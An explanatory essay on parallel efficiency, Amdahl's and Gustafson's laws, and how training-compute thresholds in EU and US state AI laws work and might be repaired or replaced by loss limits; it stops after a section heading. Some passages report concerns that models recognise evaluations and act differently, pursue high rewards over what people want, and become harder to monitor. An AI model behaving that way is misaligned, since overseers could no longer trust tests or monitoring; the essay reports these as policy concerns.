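# Parallel efficiency and compute thresholds in AI regulation

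## Parallel computing and compute thresholds: the basic ideas

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that an AI model needs oversight. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training the model, that is, while adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to fit a large body of data. The European Union and three US states have enacted compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend them as a first filter for regulators, because models with more training compute tend to be more capable and a developer can estimate the total before training begins.

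Parallel computing is the use of many processors on one task at once. Every large AI model depends on it. A single A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, would need about a thousand years at top speed to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers therefore spread a training run over thousands of chips, but a thousand chips seldom do a thousand times as much as one. How far they fall short depends on the algorithm, the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parameters) and the links between the chips. The effect on a compute threshold depends on the form the shortfall takes. It may only make training take longer, it may add operations to the total, or it may leave the total correct but make it a worse guide to what the model can do.

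### Operations and operations per second

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Total operations are measured in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that an A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Multiplying that weekly figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the maximum FLOP a run can have performed.

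US Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in October 2023, used both units. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total that measures training actually done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a separate duty for cloud companies to report on well-connected clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster's speed determines how much its owner could train in a given time. At exactly 10^20 operations per second, a cluster needs a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations.

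People easily confuse total operations with operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, spells out "FLOPs" as operations per second when it describes the American training thresholds, which count total operations. On that reading, California's law would cover a model only if its developer owned a machine a million times faster than the executive order's threshold for computing clusters.

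### Speedup and parallel efficiency

Speedup is the time a task takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many. Parallel efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of processors. If a task takes 100 hours on one processor and 2 hours on 100 processors, the speedup is 50 and the efficiency is 0.5, or 50%. An efficiency of 1 means that the speedup equals the number of processors.

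The classic argument for expecting little from parallel computing comes from Amdahl (1967), a short, equation-free conference paper by an IBM engineer. Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions in computing jobs went on data-management "housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential because each step had to wait for the one before. A specialised installation might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even with unlimited processors for everything else, the job could then run only five to seven times faster.

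Later writers put the argument into a formula. Let s be the share of a one-processor run that is serial, meaning that only one processor can work on it at a time, and let N be the number of processors. The serial part takes as long as before, and the rest takes one Nth of its former time:

Speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of a task is serial, 1,000 processors give a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6, and the efficiency is about 2%. Adding more processors can't raise the speedup above 20, because the serial 5% remains.

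Two decades later, measurements from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, seemed to refute this. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs simulated stress in a beam, waves on a surface and an unstable fluid. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of their work was serial. For those serial fractions, Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200.

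Gustafson's explanation was that people with a bigger machine do not run the old problem on it. They keep the waiting time roughly constant and enlarge the problem, with a finer grid or more time steps. Loading the program and similar serial chores take about as long as before, so nearly all the growth is in the part that processors can share. Gustafson therefore started from the parallel run and asked how long one processor would have needed for the same enlarged task. If s′ is the serial share of the parallel run, the answer is the "scaled speedup":

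Scaled speedup = N − (N − 1) × s′

With 1,000 processors and a serial share of 5% this comes to about 950, an efficiency of 95%. The two formulas part company quickly as processors are added:

| Processors | Amdahl: 5% of the one-processor run is serial | Gustafson: 5% of the parallel run is serial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | speedup 6.9, efficiency 69% | speedup 9.6, efficiency 96% |
| 100 | speedup 16.8, efficiency 17% | speedup 95, efficiency 95% |
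| 1,000 | speedup 19.6, efficiency 2% | speedup 950, efficiency 95% |

The two figures of 5% refer to different things, so the results don't contradict each other. As *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out, Gustafson's percentage is a share of the time on the parallel machine. Suppose that a run on 1,000 processors lasts 100 minutes, 5 of them serial. One processor would need those 5 minutes plus 95,000 more, so the serial share of the single-processor time is about 0.005%. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950.

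The Sandia group measured its machine both ways. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988), the longer account of the work, reports speedups of 502 to 637 with a fixed problem size and 1,009 to 1,020 when the problem grew with the number of processors. Efficiency on the same hardware was therefore 49% to 62% in the first case and above 98% in the second.

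AI developers mostly behave like Gustafson's users. With more chips they train a larger model on more data, and Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year as a result. When the task is fixed, extra chips shorten the run and need not change the total compute, even if efficiency is poor. When the task grows with the number of chips, total compute grows nearly as fast and eventually crosses the threshold. Gustafson's 95% does not measure whether the larger task was worth doing, since a grid twice as fine may barely change the engineer's answer.

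### Work and span

Amdahl's division of a task into a serial part and a parallel part is crude. In most real tasks, some steps depend on the results of others. Computer scientists describe such a task by its work, which is the total number of operations, and its span, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Shun (2018) explains in *Races and Parallelism*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that a task on N processors takes at least the time for its work divided by N, and at least the time for its span however many processors it uses. The speedup can therefore never exceed work divided by span.

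Shun's example is a computation with 18 steps, each taking one unit of time. Three steps, a sixth of the total, are strictly serial, so Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 6. But the longest chain of dependent steps has 9 steps, so the actual maximum is 18/9, or 2, and a third processor could not raise it.

If no processor is idle while a step is ready to run, the task takes no longer than the sum of the two limits, and therefore at most twice the best possible time. In this simplified model, which ignores the time needed to move data, the speedup is close to perfect as long as the number of processors is far below work divided by span.

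How far the ratio of work to span can rise depends on the algorithm. In the simple parallel version of quicksort, a common sorting method, the ratio grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. When two square tables of numbers with n rows each are multiplied in the ordinary way, the work grows with the cube of n but the span grows only with the logarithm of n, so the computation can use enormous numbers of processors. Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI models, consist largely of such multiplications, which is a large part of why they suit big clusters. Training them still involves a long chain of sequential steps, because each update of the model starts from the result of the previous one.

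A compute threshold is a limit on work, so two training runs with equal work have the same legal status even if their spans differ so much that one takes a month on a given cluster and the other takes a year.

### Three ways in which added chips disappoint

Idle time is time when processors do no operations because they are waiting for data or for each other. While one processor runs the serial part, the other 999 wait, and Amdahl's law describes this source of idle time. Communication is another source. Gustafson and colleagues estimated that if a problem that fits on one processor were spread over all 1,024, each processor would compute for about 6 milliseconds and then spend up to 4 milliseconds exchanging results with its neighbours.

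Idle time increases a run's chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run in hours, but not its number of operations. At peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks on A100s. If the chips are idle for half of the run, it takes 106,000 chip-weeks, but the total is still 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying those chip-weeks by peak speed would give 2 × 10^25, so estimating operations from chip time requires a figure for utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that is spent on the run's operations.

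Extra operations are those done only because the work is split across processors. It is often quicker for every processor to calculate a shared quantity itself than to wait for one processor to calculate it and send it to the others. Gustafson and colleagues introduced "operation efficiency" to measure this, defined as the operation count of the best one-processor method divided by that of the parallel method. They noted that processors can be busy all the time and still fall short of a full speedup.

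Suppose, in a made-up case modeled on their example, that a simulation on a square grid with N points per side takes N² + 10N operations. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid then takes 1,010,000 operations. If 100 processors split the grid, each handles a 100 by 100 section and performs 11,000 operations, for a total of 1,100,000. The result is the same, but the count is 9% higher. The same overhead would raise a training run from 0.95 × 10^25 operations to about 1.03 × 10^25. If the law counts the repeated operations, the run crosses the European threshold of 10^25 even though they don't improve the result.

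Engineers can trade idle time against repeated work. If every processor recalculates a quantity instead of waiting to receive it, the run can finish sooner but perform more operations. Parallel efficiency alone is therefore not enough to tell how the number of operations has changed. In the Amdahl example, the 1,000 processors are 98% idle, but if no work is repeated, they perform exactly as many operations as one processor would.

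Diminishing gains are harder to see because the chips are busy and no operation is repeated. The chip-hours and the operation count are both correct, but a larger task brings less benefit per operation than a smaller one. The same increase in the count therefore brings less improvement as the total grows. Going from one to two units of compute may bring a visible improvement, while going from ten to eleven brings very little.

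### What scaling laws say

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a model's training compute to its loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training stages, so lower is better. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that loss falls smoothly and fairly predictably as compute rises, provided that the developer increases parameters and data in suitable proportion. The relation is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same percentage of the loss that further training could still remove. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, that percentage would be about 11%. Gains therefore diminish as compute grows, which is one reason why thresholds lie at powers of ten. Capabilities, meaning the tasks a model can complete, follow compute much less smoothly.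 The same article reports that early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for near misses. This dispute matters little to a regulator, because a nearly right answer may be as useless, or as harmless, as an entirely wrong one. A scaling law also holds only for a given type of model and training method, and a better method shifts the whole curve.

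### The thresholds in law

Four enacted laws now use a count of training operations, and the revoked American order set the figure that three of them share.

| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 FLOP | adopted in 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | enacted in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026 |
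| Illinois, SB 315 | more than 10^26 operations | signed in July 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26 operations | issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds, among other duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can amend the threshold too, for reasons that include better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

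California's threshold is ten times higher and simpler in form. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained general model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which train the model further. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it at release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duty, which is to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027 a state department must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

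New York and Illinois have followed California closely. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's act at first also required at least $100 million in computing costs and covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois adopted the same threshold, and its governor signed the bill (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Nothing has replaced the executive order at the federal level since President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

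### False positives and false negatives

A threshold produces a false positive when it covers a model that lacks the capability of concern, and a false negative when it misses a model that has it. Maldonado describes the problems each causes. False positives burden developers with audits and reports on models that pose no catastrophic risk, and they weaken the focus of a regime meant for exceptional cases. False negatives leave risky models outside the only rules written for them.

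Extra operations make false positives more likely because they raise the count without adding capability. Idle time has this effect only if someone estimates the count from chip-hours and assumes too high a utilisation. Better algorithms make false negatives more likely because they deliver the same capability with fewer operations. Distillation does too, if the law leaves out the operations that went into the larger model.

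The European law provides a way to correct both errors. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. California's definition allows neither. The legislature did recognise that the definition could miss dangerous models. In the act's findings, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and it called for further legislation.

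Moving a compute threshold can reduce one kind of error but increase the other, and sometimes it reduces neither. Suppose one developer trains a mediocre model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, many of them repeated, while another uses a better algorithm and gets a dangerous model from 0.8 × 10^25. The European threshold of 10^25 covers the mediocre model and misses the dangerous one. A low enough threshold would cover both and a high enough one would cover neither, but no threshold based on compute alone would cover only the dangerous model. LawAI, a legal research institute, called error in both directions at once "entirely plausible" in its comments on a draft of California's report on frontier AI policy.

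## Three views on using a compute count to regulate AI

Even defenders of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but people who write about them disagree on what to do. Some would keep the compute count as it is, because it only selects models for a closer look. Others would keep it but change what it includes or where the threshold is set. A third group would replace it with another measure, such as tests of what a model can do, the size of the company that built it, or how well the model predicts text.

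### Training compute as a first filter

The case for the filter rests on a trade-off between convenience and accuracy. Developers can work out training compute cheaply and early, so they know whether a rule applies to them. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a better guide to danger, but it costs more and has to wait until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure like compute should trigger only duties that cost less and are less definitive, while costly and lasting legal demands should depend on more precise measures. Crossing a compute threshold would oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. It might also require a few precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, which the developer could drop if they turned out to be unnecessary. Any further duties would depend on the test results.

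Other fields of regulation already use thresholds to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins a thorough assessment of ecological risk only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Size is a reasonable way to choose which platforms to examine, though a large platform isn't necessarily harmful.

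Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk through three correlations. Models with more training compute have lower loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong goals. All three correlations are loose. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself, neither of which has anything to do with the model. Chaining the correlations also weakens the relationship between compute and risk. If each were 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected the two, their correlation would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and base their case for using it on its practical advantages.

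One advantage of a compute count is that a developer can calculate it before training, from the model's architecture and the amount of data. Developers have good reason to do this carefully, because large runs cost millions of dollars. A regulator can then ask for strong security while training is still under way, whereas test results and user numbers come too late for that.

Outsiders can also check the compute count. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and can confirm both without seeing the model's architecture or training data. However, it records chip-hours rather than operations.

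Evasion is also hard. With a given architecture and training method, a developer that cuts its training compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, which serves the regulator's purpose. Tuning a model's score on a particular benchmark would be much easier. The threshold also spares small companies, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, on the optimistic assumption that an H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, rents for $1.80 an hour. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, and at that rate the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years.

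Caputo (2025) adds that the count suited the way companies built AI in those years. When progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, a regulator could track chips and electricity, see which companies were scaling up, and roughly predict the kind of advance to expect.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, lists much the same advantages and describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger" for further scrutiny. It argues that any threshold must have a mechanism for updating it. It adds that training compute could be useful even where no statute sets a threshold. For example, a court deciding a negligence case could treat high training compute as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm. The article's discussion of sudden jumps in capability gives another reason to use compute as a filter. A model trained at a new scale may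 have abilities that nobody thought to test for, and a compute threshold will still flag it.

Later tests can correct a filter's mistake when it flags a harmless model, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody runs the tests, and the mistake may stay hidden until someone gets hurt. Better algorithms make such misses more common. The same article cites research that found that these improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in two and a half years.

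Heim and Koessler reply that the change is likely to be gradual and that regulators can adjust the threshold as it happens. They admit that it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but there would be reason to raise it if the models above it turn out to be harmless or if cheaper chips bring many small firms within its scope.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues instead that a threshold exists to catch dangerous abilities when they first appear, which will probably be in the models with the most training compute. A regulator could set the threshold between one generation of models and the next, test everything above it, and raise it again if the tests find nothing. The article leaves aside the separate problem of how the same abilities later spread to smaller models. This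 approach works as long as the most capable models are also the ones with the most training compute. That was roughly true when the article appeared, before reinforcement learning took up much of a training budget.

### Repairing the count

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI computing, wrote an article with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter about what had changed since the EU drafted its AI Act. At the time of drafting, pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90% to 99% of all training compute, so total compute was a fair guide to capability. The article raises three issues with using total compute since then.

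Some computing operations add much more capability to a model than others. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably GPT-4o with this extra training and longer reasoning before each answer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and Epoch AI judges that the same amount of further pretraining would have changed the scores very little. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has not published the compute figures and part of the gain came from the longer reasoning.

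The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero is a clearer example. It scored 10% on a 2024 American mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Those steps used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the underlying model.

Second, a lot of relevant computing happens outside the training run that the law counts. The count for a distilled model often leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, the larger model it learns from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's compute. Developers also use models to write training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining compute. The EU includes this compute in its total, but the revoked American order did not. Reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also take substantial compute, and Epoch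 AI found that the existing rules leave it out.

Finally, users rarely use a model on its own. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a model access to programming tools and files, with which it can do far more than it can alone. This gain involves no extra training operations, so no method of counting them would measure it.

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute and outside companies fine-tune models so often that recounting each time would be a burden. They knew that later stages could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but thought regulators should allow for this when setting the threshold and testing the model. The 1% figure is no longer relevant. Epoch AI reports that compute for reinforcement learning grew tenfold every three to five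 months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of the pretraining total, one tenfold increase brings it up to that total.

One way to fix the compute threshold is to lower it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet. Anthropic's own models support a lower threshold, since most of those it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. The nine-month doubling also supports 10^25, since what took 10^26 operations when the executive order set that threshold in October 2023 would have taken about 10^25 by April 2026.

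A lower threshold produces more false positives. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations needs about $7 million worth of computing, which many companies can afford. Restricting the rule to large developers avoids most of the burden from false positives, but it also exempts a small company whose model is dangerous. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, a threshold of 10^25 will also be as outdated by late 2028 as 10^26 is now.

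Another fix is to treat later training separately. Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, anyone who used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties that came with it. A law could also give operations in reinforcement learning more weight. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 6 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The plain total of 5.6 × 10^25 is well short of California's threshold. If each operation in reinforcement learning counts ten times, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

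Nobody knows whether ten is the right weight, and Epoch AI's evidence suggests that no fixed weight would be. How much reinforcement learning adds depends on how strong the pretrained model is and how good the reward model is. The article concludes that researchers understand the contribution of each kind of compute poorly and their interactions even less. It also says that regulators could keep up with better pretraining by updating the threshold from time to time, but they have no such easy remedy when the training process itself changes.

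The remaining fix is to add a second criterion. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. Versions of SB 1047 covered models above the compute threshold and also models with similar capabilities. Transformer calls the similar-capabilities clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it because the field changes so fast that an exact rule would soon be wrong. The clause covers capable models that took little compute, but it also means a developer can't tell from its training plan whether the law applies. Being able to tell in advance was one of the main reasons for counting operations.

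### Regulating by capability or by company

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to justify a legal threshold. If nobody can say which abilities appear at which scale, there is no particular reason to think danger begins at a threshold such as 10^26. Even a correct threshold would soon be outdated if methods keep changing.

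Heim and Koessler answer Hooker directly. They grant that she raises relevant problems, and they cite her to support their own statement that compute is a very crude proxy. But they object that she misdescribes the laws, in which crossing the threshold mostly leads to reporting and testing and does not settle how dangerous a model is. The remaining dispute is whether a crude and shifting proxy is good enough for choosing which models to examine. The growth of reinforcement learning has helped Hooker's side on that question, because a threshold can't select the right models if those that most need examining fall below it.

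Both sides also agree that many harms have little to do with scale. A small model can produce fake sexual images of real people or discriminate against job applicants. Heim and Koessler would address bias through rules on how people use AI, and privacy and copyright through rules for all general-purpose models. Most AI law in their scheme would not use compute.

The most direct alternative is to test for the dangerous ability itself. If a legislature worries about biological weapons, it can require developers to test whether their models give an amateur real help in making one. The result would not depend on the number of chips, their parallel efficiency or the training method.

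Transformer objects that somebody must still decide which models to test. Testing every new model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of systems that could not plausibly be dangerous, which only the largest companies could easily afford. This is a strong argument against testing every model but a weaker one against testing in general, since a cheap preliminary test could identify the models that need full evaluation. Testing has also become harder as models have improved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects stronger models to become better at recognising when they are being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

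Rules aimed at large developers avoid the question of which model to count. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for them in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). If a company trains a large model, distils it into a smaller one and uses a third to write training data, lawyers could argue at length about which operations count towards which model, but one company carried out all of them. Epoch AI mentions regulating organisations as a way to avoid disputes over the exact definition of compute. Such rules can also cover security and the models that a company uses internally and never releases.

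A company's size is also an imperfect proxy, since a large firm may build nothing dangerous and a small one may build something dangerous by using an efficient method or starting from a published model. Legislators must also choose how to measure size. Revenue, which California uses for its heaviest duty, can be close to zero at a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. People who favour these rules can answer that the first models with a new dangerous ability will probably come from companies with large research budgets. Supporters of compute thresholds make the same assumption about large training runs, but an assumption about a company's total resources does not fail when a single run becomes cheaper.

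### Limits on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies compare and limit their models by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2, which is the same average uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

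Pachocki argues that current AI systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is the best sign of what will come next. Ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models score close to 100%, but loss keeps falling, and a company can measure it before the later stages of training begin. He proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

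Such a limit is stricter than the thresholds in law. Crossing 10^25 operations in Europe brings duties but does not oblige anyone to stop. Under Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter demands need better measures, a limit on development should use a closer proxy than a reporting rule does.

In some ways, loss is a closer proxy than compute. Repeated work on parallel processors can push a training run over a compute threshold without changing the model's loss. Better pretraining methods also lower the loss, but an operation count doesn't reflect that improvement.

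OpenAI's published figures give an idea of the pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model stood at 0.732 in November 2026. At the recent rate, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

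Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own figures and named three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the comparison he drew between OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks:

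| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable by 12 points. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Anthropic's loss is measured differently from OpenAI's, so the figures are not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit set at GPT-4's level would not have prevented most of the progress made in that time.

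Kaplan's next drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. The model could still be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer wouldn't lose sales, whereas a developer that lowered its score on practical tasks would have to sell a worse product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in the text, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it hard to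 tell whether an unusual training objective was meant to make the loss look worse.

The last drawback is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can lead a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan offers early evidence from four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. On an automated audit where lower scores mean less misbehaviour, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. But he acknowledges that the largest model was also the most aware of being tested, which may partly explain its score. He also concedes OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes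 them harder to monitor.

Pachocki had anticipated part of this. Larsen and colleagues note that his list of difficulties includes advances outside pretraining and comparison between companies. The difficulty of comparing companies looks manageable. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token, but several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard.

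In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov makes a first estimate of how much a loss limit would slow progress. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a loss limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly under a real limit, when companies would put all their effort into the other stages.

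Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit would be worth having but that other ways of slowing progress are better. Besides gaming, they worry mainly that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly once the limit ended or someone broke it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes a similar concern to Anthropic. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", so Kaplan and Pachocki are closer than the exchange suggests. They differ mainly on how much to rely on loss.

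### Questions of fact behind the disagreement

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how many harmless models a law may burden to catch one additional dangerous one. Others depend on facts about parallel computing, such as how much of a large training run is wasted. If many of the operations barely improve the model, the count overstates its capability, and two models with the same count may differ widely in capability. That would strengthen Hooker's case. Idle chips would weaken the filter less, but they would make it harder for a cloud company to check a developer's figure.

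Whether repeated work counts toward a threshold depends on the counting method. Heim and Koessler prefer to calculate operations from the architecture and the data, which excludes repeated work. An estimate from hardware use may include it. Heim and Koessler doubt that such details matter much while training compute grows fourfold a year. Their doubt is reasonable, since at that rate a 9% error equals about three weeks of growth. The error matters more for a developer that plans its run to finish just below the threshold.

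A regulator could also watch for large clusters of well-connected chips. This would provide information beyond the total compute count if only such clusters can train a leading model. But if scattered chips can produce the same model with the same number of operations, a rule based on clusters would miss it, and the total would be the better criterion.

The count covers only training, but users can run a finished model many times in parallel on one problem and choose among the answers. Training compute remains a reasonable basis for a filter if this adds only a little capability. If it adds a lot, anyone with enough chips could get a model below the threshold to match one above it, and neither a lower threshold nor a limit on pretraining loss would prevent that.

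Supporters' case for the count depends most on how much architecture and training method change the capability a developer gets from each operation. If efficiency improved steadily and equally for every developer, regulators would only need to update the threshold every year or two. But if one developer needs only a tenth of the compute another needs at the same time to reach the same capability, a threshold low enough to catch the efficient developer's dangerous model will also catch models from the other developer that are no more capable than an efficient one trained with a tenth of the compute.

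## How much a training run gains from larger batches

The updates in a training run must happen one after another, but many chips can share the work within each update. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each update, usually counted in tokens. A larger batch lets more chips work at once, and up to a point it also makes each update more useful, so the run needs fewer updates. Beyond that point, a larger batch saves little time and mostly adds operations, which still count toward a compute threshold.

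### How data parallelism works

Developers usually share a batch among chips through data parallelism. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes this method along with several ways of splitting up the model itself. The developer puts a copy of the model on each chip, or on each group of chips if the model is too big for one. Each copy receives a different part of the batch and computes a gradient from it. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows which way and how strongly to change each parameter to lower the loss. The chips then exchange and average their gradients, and every copy applies the same update, so the copies are identical again.

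Each chip computes its gradient from a small sample of text, which gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient, the one that would reflect all the text the model could learn from. Averaging over more texts reduces the noise, but only with the square root of their number. If the noise from a single text is ten times as large as the true gradient, averaging over 100 texts cuts the noise to the size of the gradient, and averaging over 10,000 cuts it to a tenth of that. Another 10,000 texts would double the number of operations but only reduce the noise from 10% to 7% of the gradient. The update from the first 10,000 already points in almost exactly the right direction, so the extra texts hardly improve it.

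### The trade-off between steps and operations

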